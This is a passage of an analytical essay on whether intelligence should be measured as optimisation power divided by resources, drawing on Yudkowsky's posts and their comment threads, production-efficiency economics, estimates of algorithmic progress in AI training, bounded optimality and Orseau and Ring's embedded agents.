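In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by the resources used was very naive, and he offered his own counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, in the same domain and with the same preferences. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the 80-bit mind was probably better designed.

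Two minds with the same ratio of bits to operations can differ enormously in skill. If one blind guess takes one operation, the best of a trillion guesses falls on average in the top trillionth of outcomes, which is worth about 40 bits. The 40-bit mind, which uses a trillion operations, may therefore be doing no better than guessing. Another trillion guesses would add only one bit, and reaching 80 bits by guessing would take about 10²⁴ operations. The 80-bit mind needs only two trillion. The ratio hides this difference because it divides a logarithmic measure by a linear count.

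Subtracting the bits that blind guessing would have gained with the same number of operations leaves the two minds with about 0 and 39 bits, which looks right. But this requires every guess to take a fixed number of operations, and guesses about how to run a country or design a drug don't.

Yudkowsky reasonably asked why a partial derivative, which divides the extra output by the extra resource, is less naive than dividing total output by total resources. It is less naive because economists don't use the derivative to rate a bakery as a whole. If a second oven adds fewer loaves than the first, the derivative falls, but economists don't conclude that the baker has become less skilled.

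In the end he admitted that "divide by total resources" was handwaving, meant more as a reminder to pay attention to resources than as a recipe for a useful number. He was comparing evolution with human engineers on equal terms, and thought that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would far outdo biology. This comparison only ranks the two, and he accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can't be compared.

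### The same mind with more to spend

Readers who took the ratio literally soon found cases where it goes wrong. One asked about an AI whose owner can double its optimisation power by tripling its resources. After ten such improvements, the AI has 1,024 times its original optimisation power and 59,049 times its original resources. Its measured intelligence has therefore fallen by more than 98 per cent, even though it might by then be able to take over the world.

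Another reader replied that any sensible agent with three times the resources can do at least three times as much of what it did before. That is true of separate jobs, since an agent that hits three independent 10-bit targets has hit a joint target of 30 bits. But if there is only one job, three attempts at it are worth only about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) more than one. The first reader added that AI algorithms typically gain less than proportionally from extra resources, and that mathematicians have proved in many cases that they must.

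He also asked whether a mouse is more intelligent than an ant. The mouse has much more optimisation power, but it also has roughly 70 million neurons, against perhaps a quarter of a million for the ant. If we divide by the number of neurons, the mouse needs 280 times as many bits as the ant to get the same score. Suppose the ant's best efforts are worth 10 bits, which means hitting a target of about one outcome in a thousand. The mouse would then have to hit a target of one in 10⁸⁴³. The reader argued that a definition under which the ant might win is far from the everyday meaning of "intelligence", though he did not claim that the ant would win.

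A third case compares two AI programs. One runs on a supercomputer and thinks at a third-grade level. The other runs on a phone, uses a thousandth of the resources and thinks at a second-grade level. The commenter who described them thought everyone would call the supercomputer's program more intelligent, however inefficient it was. A programmer might well admire the phone's program more, and Yudkowsky's ratio gives a reason to, but that is a judgement about design. People who ask which of two systems is more intelligent usually want to know what each can work out.

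One commenter objected that if somebody gives you so much money that the last of it hardly helps you, that doesn't make you stupider. Another defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing the resources an agent owns from the resources it uses on a task. If you can solve a problem for five dollars and then receive a million, you can still solve it for five dollars, so your score stays the same.

This defence works as long as the extra money stays in the bank. It fails when an agent spends the money and gets a better result by it, but with diminishing returns. In the example with 1,024 outcomes, let each option cost one unit of resources:

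| Agent | Options used | Bits | Bits per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no choice | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Perfect chooser | 4 | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| Perfect chooser | 256 | 8.0 | 0.03 |
| Poor chooser paying for all 256 | 256 | 4.0 | 0.02 |

The perfect chooser makes no mistakes in either row, but its score drops to about a nineteenth when it has more resources. The agent with no choice, which could be the AI on a disk or the brick in its place, scores highest. The ratio ranks the perfect chooser above the poor one when both use 256 options. It is reliable here only when both agents have the same divisor, in which case dividing doesn't affect their ranking.

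A further comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed scalability, the ability to use more resources when they become available and to get by on fewer, as a separate dimension of intelligence. An observer who sees one mind use a trillion operations and the other two trillion doesn't know how either would do with the other's number of operations. The 40-bit mind might gain nothing from a second trillion, and the 80-bit mind might not run at all on only one trillion.

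The numerator is also a problem. A commenter named Toby described two tasks, each of which requires an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. This task seems much harder, but success scores fewer bits because vastly more outputs qualify. A few lines of code can solve the first task almost instantly, so they would score higher per operation than any composer working on the second.

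Yudkowsky replied that the task looks easy only because a human sees the short program at once and doesn't notice the work of inventing it. A mind that could only submit strings to a tester and learn whether each one passed would find identical digits harder to produce than a song. He therefore preferred to ask how hard it is to find an algorithm that solves the problem. Another comment objected that if the tester gave partial credit for close answers, identical digits would still be much easier to produce than a song. On Yudkowsky's account, the credit belongs largely to whoever wrote the few lines of code, so the resources to divide by would have to include the programmer's effort.

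### What counts as a resource depends on the goal

All these cases assume that an observer can tell what an agent's resources are. That is harder than it sounds under the decision-theory definition mentioned earlier, which counts anything with an opportunity cost as a resource (using it for one goal rules out using it for another). The commenter who proposed this definition drew two conclusions from it.

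One problem with dividing by resources is that whether something is a resource for an agent depends on the agent's ultimate goal. Suppose a merchant and a hermit each inherit a kilogram of gold and give it away during a project that achieves 20 bits of optimisation. The merchant has given up something he could have used to buy a ship, while the hermit has given up nothing, because he wants nothing that gold can buy. The gold therefore belongs in the merchant's divisor but not in the hermit's, and their scores no longer share a unit. Yudkowsky chose bits so that he could compare minds that want different things, and dividing by resources removes this advantage.

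The other conclusion is that division makes sense only for intermediate goals. We can reasonably ask how efficiently an agent used its resources to get a ship, since it wants other things too. But the commenter thought it never made sense to ask how efficiently an agent uses its resources to achieve everything it values, because it then has nothing else to save them for. The formula supports this, because a preference ordering ranks whole outcomes, including whatever the agent has left at the end. If the merchant would like to have the ship and also keep half the gold, that outcome already ranks higher than having the ship alone and earns more bits, so dividing by the gold spent would count his thrift twice.

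A reader of the October posts proposed leaving out the word "efficient" for a similar reason. If efficiency matters, it can go into the goal, as a deadline or a budget. A wasteful agent will often fail if it has to solve many kinds of problem, some with limits on time and money. The reader also checked Legg and Hutter's 71 definitions and found only two that mentioned resources.

A later commenter considered dividing by a physical quantity such as energy, which might seem independent of anybody's goals, and found this circular. A man dying of thirst in the desert gains nothing from a diamond, and most agents can do nothing with the energy in an atomic nucleus. The divisor therefore has to include only the energy an agent can use, which depends partly on how intelligent the agent is. Uranium ore is a resource for a country with nuclear engineers, but it was hardly one for a medieval king.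 If the divisor includes everything an agent could use, learning physics increases it and lowers the engineers' score.

Official position raises the opposite difficulty, because it may not appear in the divisor. A minister who signs a decree uses a minute and a little ink. If the decree brings about an outcome that she ranks in the top millionth, she scores about 20 bits while using almost no resources. Politicians do speak of spending political capital, and some authority diminishes with use, but much of it doesn't. Dividing by resources would lower the billionaire's score but barely change the minister's.

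### Adding up unlike resources

Even if people agree on which resources to count, they still have to combine them into one number before dividing. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives this problem more space than any other. Division suits fungible things, whose units can replace one another, such as litres of petrol or processor cycles. The products of thought are mostly not fungible. For example, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Yudkowsky asked how well he has done, and how much resource he has used, if he writes a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories.

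Economists would value the resources at market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this only leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations. We also can't use an economy's own prices to measure its intelligence, since a more capable economy might value the same things quite differently.

He then tried to value resources by how the mind itself trades them off. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had pointed out that an AI should spread a fungible resource such as computing power so that it can't gain by moving a unit from one task to another. Then the last unit spent on each task adds the same expected utility, which gives the AI a common measure of value. This is useful to an engineer choosing between algorithms inside an AI. But it assumes that the AI has balanced its resources well, which is what an outside observer wants to find out. If a mind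 prefers two units of processing to one unit of memory, this may reflect their real worth, or the mind may be bad at using one of them.

So he asked Hanson and any other economist whether production theory could do better. He took it as given that information is mostly not fungible and that systems with different preferences should be comparable. The observer may not assume the system's intelligence or its preferences, and nobody supplies a correct list of internal tasks or prices. He added that the market's evidence about IQ covers only differences among humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

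Hanson did not offer such a theory. As Yudkowsky understood him, he asked instead how a general concept of intelligence would be useful to economics. Yudkowsky answered on 30 October that without intelligence there would be no car designs and so no cars. He again acknowledged that it might be hard to rank all intelligences in a single order.

### Three minds that reach 40 bits

An example shows which comparisons are possible without weighting one resource against another. Suppose three minds each reach 40 bits on the same task. Ada uses 2 units of processing (CPU) and 8 of memory (RAM), Ben uses 8 and 2, and Cleo uses 8 and 8.

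Cleo is the least efficient. Ada gets the same result with the same memory and a quarter of the processing, and Ben gets it with the same processing and a quarter of the memory. No positive prices could reverse this. Ada and Ben are another matter, because each uses less of one resource and more of the other. To rank them, someone has to set a price:

| Price of CPU, if RAM costs 1 | Ada: cost, bits per unit of cost | Ben: cost, bits per unit of cost | Cleo: cost, bits per unit of cost |
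|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9, 4.4 | 6, 6.7 | 12, 3.3 |
| 1 | 10, 4.0 | 10, 4.0 | 16, 2.5 |
| 2 | 12, 3.3 | 18, 2.2 | 24, 1.7 |

Ben is more intelligent than Ada if processing is cheap, and less intelligent if it is expensive. A shortage of memory chips could reverse their order even if both kept working the same way. The ranking that holds at all prices is the partial ordering that Yudkowsky feared he would have to accept, in which Ada and Ben are both above Cleo but neither is above the other.

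Economists have had a method for such cases since M. J. Farrell's *The Measurement of Productive Efficiency* (1957). Farrell separated technical efficiency, using no more inputs than the output requires, from price efficiency, choosing the right mix of inputs at the going prices. His method draws a frontier through the best performers observed and measures how far a producer could shrink all its inputs in proportion before reaching it. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes extended the idea to producers with several outputs in *Measuring the Efficiency of Decision Making Units* (1978), with a view to public programmes, whose results often have no market price. Each producer is scored using the input and output weights that give it the highest score, provided that no producer scores above 1 with the same weights.

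Neither work is about minds, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky mentioned these methods in their exchange, so applying them to Ada, Ben and Cleo is an extrapolation. Ada can choose weights that emphasise processing and Ben can choose weights that emphasise memory, so both score 1. The frontier between them is a straight line of mixtures. Someone with many such tasks could give half to Ada and half to Ben, using an average of 5 units of each resource per task. Cleo uses 8 of each, so her efficiency is 5/8, or 0.625. The method therefore adds to the partial ordering a measure of how wasteful Cleo is, but it still does not rank Ada against Ben.

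The efficiency score has weaknesses. It depends on the mixtures, which mean little if there is only one task and nobody can split it. It also depends on which other minds are in the sample. If a fourth mind, Dov, reaches 40 bits with 3 units of each resource, Cleo's efficiency falls to 0.375, though she has not changed. If every mind in the sample is wasteful, the least wasteful will still score 1. A longer list of inputs also leaves fewer comparisons. Once the list includes time, electricity, tools, data and helpers, nearly every mind uses less of something than its rivals do, and so scores 1.

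All three minds also reached the same 40 bits, which avoids the difficulty with the 40-bit and 80-bit minds. The 1978 method assumes that doubling the inputs should double the output. Applying that assumption to bits would bring back the ratio's original fault.

A frontier at least lets us include money, troops and computing without first deciding what each is worth. But someone still has to list them as inputs, and so has to decide beforehand that they aren't part of intelligence, as the first critic of Yudkowsky's definition suspected. Listing an ability as an input means it is counted as a resource used, when it would otherwise count in the producer's favour.

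### Money as the divisor

Developers sell the use of AI models at published prices, so money has become a practical divisor for AI. Hans Gundlach and colleagues used these prices in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025) to track the cost of reaching a given level of performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They found that this cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Fixing the level of performance was a sound choice because it makes the comparison like the one between Ada, Ben and Cleo, and no one has to decide whether 80 points are twice as good as 40.

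But prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when competition makes sellers accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, which any company can download and run, and by allowing for the fall in hardware prices. They estimated that better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 a year. That is the relevant figure if "intelligence per dollar" is meant to describe the programs, and most people would have guessed a higher one from the prices alone.

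The choice of dates can also change the direction of the trend. If a given result costs 10 cents in January, 4 in June and 6 in December, it has become cheaper over the year but more expensive since June. Both statements about the price are true, but it would be very odd to conclude that AI had become more intelligent over the year and less intelligent since June. If a company halves the price of a model, the model's bits per dollar double even though the program has not changed.

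## Can the cleverness of a program be separated from its resources?

An early reply to the power objection, in the thread under *Aiming at the Target*, used two thought experiments instead of dividing by resources. The commenter first imagined two AI programs, A and B, running with identical resources, including the computer and tools such as telepresence robots and nanotechnology. If A gets more done in less time, or reaches a world it likes much better, then A has the cleverer source code. The commenter then imagined running a single program twice, with more resources the second time. The better-equipped copy wins, and the code can't explain its advantage because it is the same in both. On this view, intelligence is the cleverness of the source code and power is the available resources.

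This same-resources comparison deals well with several earlier cases. The perfect chooser with 4 options and the perfect chooser with 256 run the same program, so they are equally intelligent however far apart their scores are. The AI on a disk can show its intelligence once somebody copies it to a machine with a robot arm. Nobody has to decide how much weight to give memory or processing, because both programs get the same amount of each.

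But the comparison doesn't achieve one of Yudkowsky's aims, which was to recognise intelligence by watching what happens in the world. It requires a copy of each program and the freedom to run it on other equipment. Software engineers often have both, but the method can't be used on people, because nobody can run Stalin's mind with Richard Trevithick's resources to see how far it would have got.

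The commenter's conclusion also relies on some unstated assumptions. A and B must rank in the same order whatever equal amount of resources they are given, or else the answer depends on the amount. Extra resources must never make a program do worse. If two agents own different things, there must be a way to tell which owns more. And the code must be separable from the machine that runs it.

### When the better program depends on the budget

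Suppose A and B achieve the following scores:

| Program | Bits with 1 unit of resources | Bits with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 80 |

A is 10 bits ahead on the small budget and B is 35 bits ahead on the large one. If A gains 2.5 bits and B gains 25 with every tenfold increase in resources, their performance curves cross at about 2.8 units. Neither program is cleverer at every budget, so the result is again a partial ordering, even though there is only one kind of resource and so no prices to dispute.

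An average over budgets would rank one program above the other, but the ranking depends on the weights. B has the higher average if the 100-unit budget gets more than about 22 per cent of the weight; otherwise A does. Neither program's code determines which budgets matter more, so someone has to choose the weights.

Crossing curves also make it impossible to say how much of an improvement is due to the program. Suppose a company replaces A on 1 unit with B on 100 units, and its score rises from 40 bits to 80. If it changed the program first, the new program lowered the score by 10 bits and the new hardware then raised it by 50. If it bought the hardware first, the hardware added 5 bits and the new program then added 35. The program's contribution therefore depends on the order of the changes, even though both orders end with the same system.

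Insertion sort orders a list by taking the items one at a time and slotting each into place among those already sorted. For *n* items in random order, this takes about *n*²/4 comparisons. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, which takes about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons. It also has to copy items back and forth, so suppose each of its comparisons takes four steps, compared with one for insertion sort. In 100 steps, insertion sort can sort 20 items and merge sort only 8. In a billion steps, insertion sort can sort about 63,000 items and merge sort nearly 11 million.

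Programmers usually call merge sort the better algorithm because they worry about long lists. Many standard sorting routines combine the two methods, using insertion sort for short stretches. Someone could likewise write a program that checks its budget and runs A below 2.8 units and B above. Apart from the small overhead of checking, it would do at least as well as either on every budget, so it would be cleverer than both by the commenter's test, although that test would still not rank A and B against each other.

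### Evidence from AI training

AI developers make same-resources comparisons when they choose how to train a model. Here the program is the training procedure, and the main resource is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers usually express an improvement as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given result. If a new procedure needs a tenth of the compute at every level of performance, the old and new procedures' curves of performance against compute are parallel when compute is on a logarithmic scale. The factor of ten then describes the code alone, as the 2008 commenter wanted.

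*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) relied on a picture of this kind. It estimated from data on hundreds of models that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The analysis also allowed for improvements that help more at larger scales because they make the curves steeper, but this effect looked negligible in the available data, and the final model left it out.

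Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training language models of three kinds: a modern Transformer, the design behind today's large language models; a Transformer without several improvements made since 2017; and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each design and measured how well the models predicted text.

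The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap between the two kinds of Transformer stayed roughly constant.

The Transformer beat the LSTM at both targets Gundlach and colleagues tested, though by different margins, so the curves did not cross in that range. But they raise the possibility of an algorithm that does worse at small scales and better at large ones, which a researcher with a modest computer would probably discard.

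They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. Together these account for 88 per cent of the total 3,360-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total improvement might be about 20-fold. A small developer would then have gained less from better programs than from better chips, since Moore's law would bring a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years.

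The choice of comparison program also makes a large difference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that all use the same refinement, mixture of experts, with a larger compute budget each year. Their advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when measured against a plain Transformer. The code does not get any cleverer over the years, so all the growth measured against the LSTM comes from larger budgets.

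Even at one scale, credit for a program's performance doesn't divide neatly among its parts. When the researchers measured individual improvements separately and multiplied the results, they predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but combining the improvements produced a 7.9-fold gain.

The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute at small scales, but the factor of 352 is an extrapolation that could easily be wrong. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. Extending their results to 10²² operations goes beyond the data by a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better.

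Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* offers some independent support for the general point, describing a similar difficulty in image recognition. An early model can soon reach an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little, but it may need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case the algorithms seem to account for almost all of the progress.

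### How fast are the programs improving?

If the curves were parallel, estimates of yearly progress should agree whichever level of performance researchers chose, apart from errors in the data. Recent estimates disagree widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale of capability and fitted a line to each of three families of models:

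capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute and *b* is the quality of its training procedure. On average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a sixfold fall in compute requirements each year. But *k* varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between the families, enough for the central estimate to range from 4-fold to 20-fold. The method also assumes that *k* doesn't improve over time. Ho and colleagues note that it might, but say they lacked the data to test this.

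*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher figure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. For each of many levels of capability, the analysis finds the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute, and fits a line through them over time. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold per year, while an average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold. Its author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

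At the lower end, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, for a target that is now very easy to reach.

| Source | Yearly fall in training needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× |
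| Cunningham and colleagues | about 2.5× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | nearly 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| Epoch AI (one author's best guess) | 10× (range 2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× |

Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists three figures of about 3- or 4-fold a year. One is the 2024 estimate in the table, which concerns the compute needed to train a model. Another is a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The third, from *The Price of Progress*, concerns the price of using a model.

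Much of the spread is probably due to poor data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Epoch AI reports that lines drawn through a handful of models have sometimes implied gains of 30,000-fold a year. The spread is what we would expect if the curves had different slopes, but it doesn't prove that they do.

It is also doubtful that all the gains come from better programs. Epoch AI's essay argues that better training data may account for most of them. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, using 3 per cent of the training compute, because it learned from BERT's outputs. Two training procedures with the same compute don't have the same resources if only one of them can learn from a finished model.

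Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account of algorithmic progress would also allow for its dependence on scale. An invented formula shows how much this could matter:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Increasing the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*, raises capability only until *A* reaches the training compute, *T*. If *A* rises from 10 to 1,000, the capability of a developer with 10 units of compute stays at 100, while that of a developer with 1,000 units rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The two developers would therefore give different but correct answers if asked how much better the new algorithms are.

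### When more resources make a program worse

The commenter assumed that a program always does better with more resources. A sensible program can at least avoid doing worse by ignoring whatever it doesn't need, but other programs might do worse.

Suppose a program examines every option before it acts, taking a minute over each, and the opportunity disappears after an hour. With 50 options it finishes in time and picks the best, but with 256 it is still examining them when the hour ends, and gets nothing. A better program would stop after 59 minutes and take the best option found so far.

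An observer could fix the comparison by scoring each program on the best result it could get with any part of its resources. The chooser would then score as if it had only 60 options. But this score credits the chooser with a skill it lacks, because the observer has discarded the other options for it, and knowing what to ignore is surely part of being clever.

Extra options can harm even a program that makes no such mistakes, because other agents react to them. Suppose a program is selling a car, and the buyer knows that its owner will let it accept £8,000. The buyer will hold out for that price. If the owner had forbidden any sale below £9,000, the buyer might have paid £9,000. Permission to accept less gives the program a wider range of outcomes, and so more power in the ordinary sense, but leads to an outcome its owner likes less. Ignoring the permission helps only if the program can convince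 the buyer that it won't accept less than £9,000.

### The talker and the man with weapons

An observer must also be able to tell which of two agents has more resources, which is hard in the earlier case of the AI that can only talk and the man carrying weapons.

The commenter's method would be to give each of them the other's equipment. This is possible, at least in imagination. We can lock the man in a room with a telephone, and we can connect the AI to a robot body that can carry weapons. Some invented scores show what might happen:

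| Equipment | AI | Man |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone line | 30 bits | 10 bits |
| Weapons and a body to use them | 15 bits | 20 bits |

With their original equipment, the AI beats the man by 30 bits to 20. If both have the telephone, the AI wins, but if both have the weapons, the man wins, so the method doesn't rank their programs. It doesn't rank the equipment either, because the telephone is worth more to the AI and the weapons are worth more to the man.

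The difficulty comes from the word "more". One set of resources clearly exceeds another if it contains everything in the other plus something else. Two computers and a robot are more than one computer and a robot. But neither a telephone line nor a crate of weapons contains the other, so ranking them requires a price or some other common measure. The commenter also claimed that a stupid agent with powerful nanotechnology dominates a clever one with human servants. Neither agent's resources contain the other's, and nanotechnology may be of little use to an agent too stupid to design anything with it.

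Giving both contestants the telephone and the weapons would make their resources equal again, but the result would apply only to that combination. The AI might use only the telephone, in which case the contest would mostly test persuasion.

AI developers face a milder version of this problem because computing uses several different resources. Flash Attention, a method for speeding up Transformers, saves time and energy without changing the number of arithmetic operations. It therefore gives a program an advantage when programs are compared over equal hours, but not when they are compared over equal numbers of operations.

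Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raise a similar question about when to count computing. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate that the change to such models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, but add that the models cost substantially more to run. A comparison that holds only training compute equal therefore favours reasoning models. Their advantage would be smaller, or perhaps disappear, if the cost of each answer were also held equal.

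### Software and its interpreter

Even with identical equipment, it may be a mistake to credit the code itself with cleverness. Michael Timothy Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the concept of intelligent software is flawed. A program is a configuration of symbols that does nothing until something interprets it. Bennett writes the software as *f*₁, the interpreter that runs it as *f*₂, and the reality in which it pursues its goals as *f*₃. We can observe only the combined result, *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)). A claim about how well *f*₁ performs by itself is subjective, because a different interpreter could make the same software behave differently.

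Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism" after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that an immaterial mind controls the body through the brain's pineal gland. He compares software to the mind, hardware to the body, and the interpreter between them to the gland. He thinks there is really only hardware in various configurations.

Suppose a computer has a built-in instruction that returns an excellent chess move for any position. On that computer, a program with only this instruction will beat every program that has to work out its moves slowly. On an ordinary computer, the same program produces an error. It is most natural to say that the chess skill is in the machine, but the same-resources comparison would rank the one-line program first.

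Bennett's argument does less damage to the comparison itself than to the conclusion that the commenter drew from it. "A beats B on this computer, in these surroundings" keeps *f*₂ and *f*₃ fixed, and it is a perfectly objective statement. The commenter had in fact included the computer's architecture among the shared resources. The trouble starts when someone shortens the statement to "A is cleverer than B". (Formal measures of intelligence have a related problem with their choice of reference machine.)

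Bennett proposes to describe mind, body and surroundings as parts of one system instead of dividing software from hardware. He draws on enactivism, a view in cognitive science on which thinking extends into the world. On this view, when someone solves a sum with pen and paper, the pen and paper are part of the thinking, so it would be arbitrary to call the pen a resource and the person's working memory a part of their intelligence.

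Bennett's formal version starts from an "abstraction layer", a set of statements that can be true or false of some part of the world, such as a particular computer. A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct for them. A policy usually means a rule for turning what an agent observes into actions, but here it means a constraint on which outputs may follow from which inputs. Intelligence is the ability to learn, from a few examples, a policy that also works in new cases. Bennett argues that the best strategy is to choose the "weakest" policy that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities.

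This removes the line between code and machine, but an observer still has to choose an abstraction layer. Bennett accepts that the layer limits how intelligent the behaviour within it can be. His proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that the layer is fixed and that all tasks are equally likely. If one observer includes the pen and paper in the layer and another doesn't, they are studying different systems and may reach different conclusions about the same person.

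### The best program for a given machine

An older idea defines a program's merit relative to the machine it runs on. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed it in 1995 under the name "bounded optimality". *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2012), gives a compact version.

The definition starts with a machine *M*, which can run some policies and not others. At each step the machine runs the policy for a fixed time, perhaps a hundredth of a second. If the policy hasn't produced an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the computation continues in the next step. The policy's score is its average success over a set of environments, weighted by their probabilities:

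score of a policy on *M* = Σ (probability of environment × utility achieved there)

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest score among all those that *M* can run.

Suppose a robot must steer round obstacles. One program needs a minute to find a perfect route, and another finds a rough route within a hundredth of a second. The robot takes 6,000 default actions while the slow program runs, and has probably hit something by the time it finishes. On a machine 6,000 times faster, the slow program would find the perfect route within a hundredth of a second and score higher. Bounded optimality defines the best program separately for each machine, so in the earlier example A is better for the 1-unit machine and B for the 100-unit machine without contradiction.

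Bounded optimality clearly improves on definitions that ignore computing resources. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed to be as intelligent as possible, would compute forever and never act if someone tried to build it. Bounded optimality also avoids Bennett's criticism, since it makes no claim about software apart from the machine that runs it.

It still requires someone to choose the machine, the environments and their probabilities, and the utility function. Money, weapons and allies are not part of the machine, so they have to be included in the environments. A program that does best across environments where the agent starts out rich may not do best where the agent starts out poor.

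The definition also gives no way to compare programs on different machines. A natural extension would be to measure how far each program falls short of the best possible program for its own machine. If the best possible program scored 50 bits on the 1-unit machine and 90 bits on the 100-unit machine, A would fall 10 bits short on the first and B 10 bits short on the second, so they would be equally good despite their different budgets. Nobody knows the best possible score for any realistic task, so this measure remains an ideal.

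### An agent inside its world

Orseau and Ring object that in bounded optimality the agent is still outside the world it acts on. Nothing in the environment can damage its computer or alter its memory, so it is effectively immortal. They place the agent inside the world in two stages.

In the first, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and can rewrite both, although a separate, unlimited computer still computes the agent's actions. No agent can then be the best in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it no reward and gives every other agent the full reward. Any ranking of embedded agents therefore depends on which environments an observer considers likely.

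In the second stage, which they call space-time embedding, the environment also performs the agent's computations. The agent is now a pattern in the world that changes according to the world's own laws. Its value at any point in its history is:

value(history) = Σ ρ(next state | history) × [γ × *u*(new history) + value(new history)]

The term ρ is the probability that the environment produces each possible next state of the agent. The utility function *u* scores the "new history", meaning the history up to that state, and γ is the weight given to that moment. The sum runs over all possible next states. The most intelligent agent is the one whose initial program has the highest value among all programs up to a maximum length.

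Since the environment does the computing, nobody has to set a time limit. An agent can build and use a faster computer, and it may lose its memory if it fails to protect it. This gives a fairly natural way to decide which resources count as an achievement. If a program starts with nothing and earns a billion dollars, whatever it later achieves with the money counts towards the value of the initial program. Wealth that is already around the agent at the start is part of the environment, and every rival program starts with the same chance of getting it.

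Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If the maximum length is 400 bits, the agent starts as a square of 20 by 20 cells. The square contains a pattern they call its "heart", and the agent gains utility as long as the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in from outside and destroy it. A good initial square might detect and avoid the gliders.

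But a dull square can also survive because a stable pattern beside it happens to absorb every glider. That is an advantage of position, like a judge's authority or an oilfield. The definition deals with this by averaging over surroundings, weighted by ρ, so a program that does well only in rare sheltered spots gets little credit. We still have to choose ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we have little insight into it for our own universe. The choice also affects how the two programs with crossing curves rank. If we treat bits as utility, B has a higher value than A only when ρ gives more than 22 per cent probability to surroundings that supply 100 units of computing.

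The maximum length is another choice. Orseau and Ring interpret it as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write for the agent's first version. It limits stored data as well as instructions, but only at the first step. After that, the agent can grow to any size the environment allows.

The agent's boundary is also clear only at the first step. Once the cells interact, the original square and its surroundings may merge, and the heart may drift to another part of the grid. Orseau and Ring ask, without answering, what an agent is, where it ends and what it would mean for one to die. Their definition can still assign a value because it attributes everything that happens to the heart afterwards to the first 400 cells.

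## Is knowledge part of intelligence or a resource?

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot would then have vastly more optimisation power than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent. He would be no stronger and have no higher status than before, but he could think of actions that would never occur to Einstein, most of which depend on logging in to the account.

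The idiot who knows the bank password is a harder case than the one who is given a billion dollars, because the password is in his head. The money was already in the bank, and only his memory has changed. If we count what is outside an agent as wealth and what is inside as intelligence, he has become more intelligent. Comparing agents with the same resources gives the same wrong answer, because if he and Einstein sit at identical computers, the idiot will be rich within a minute and Einstein won't.

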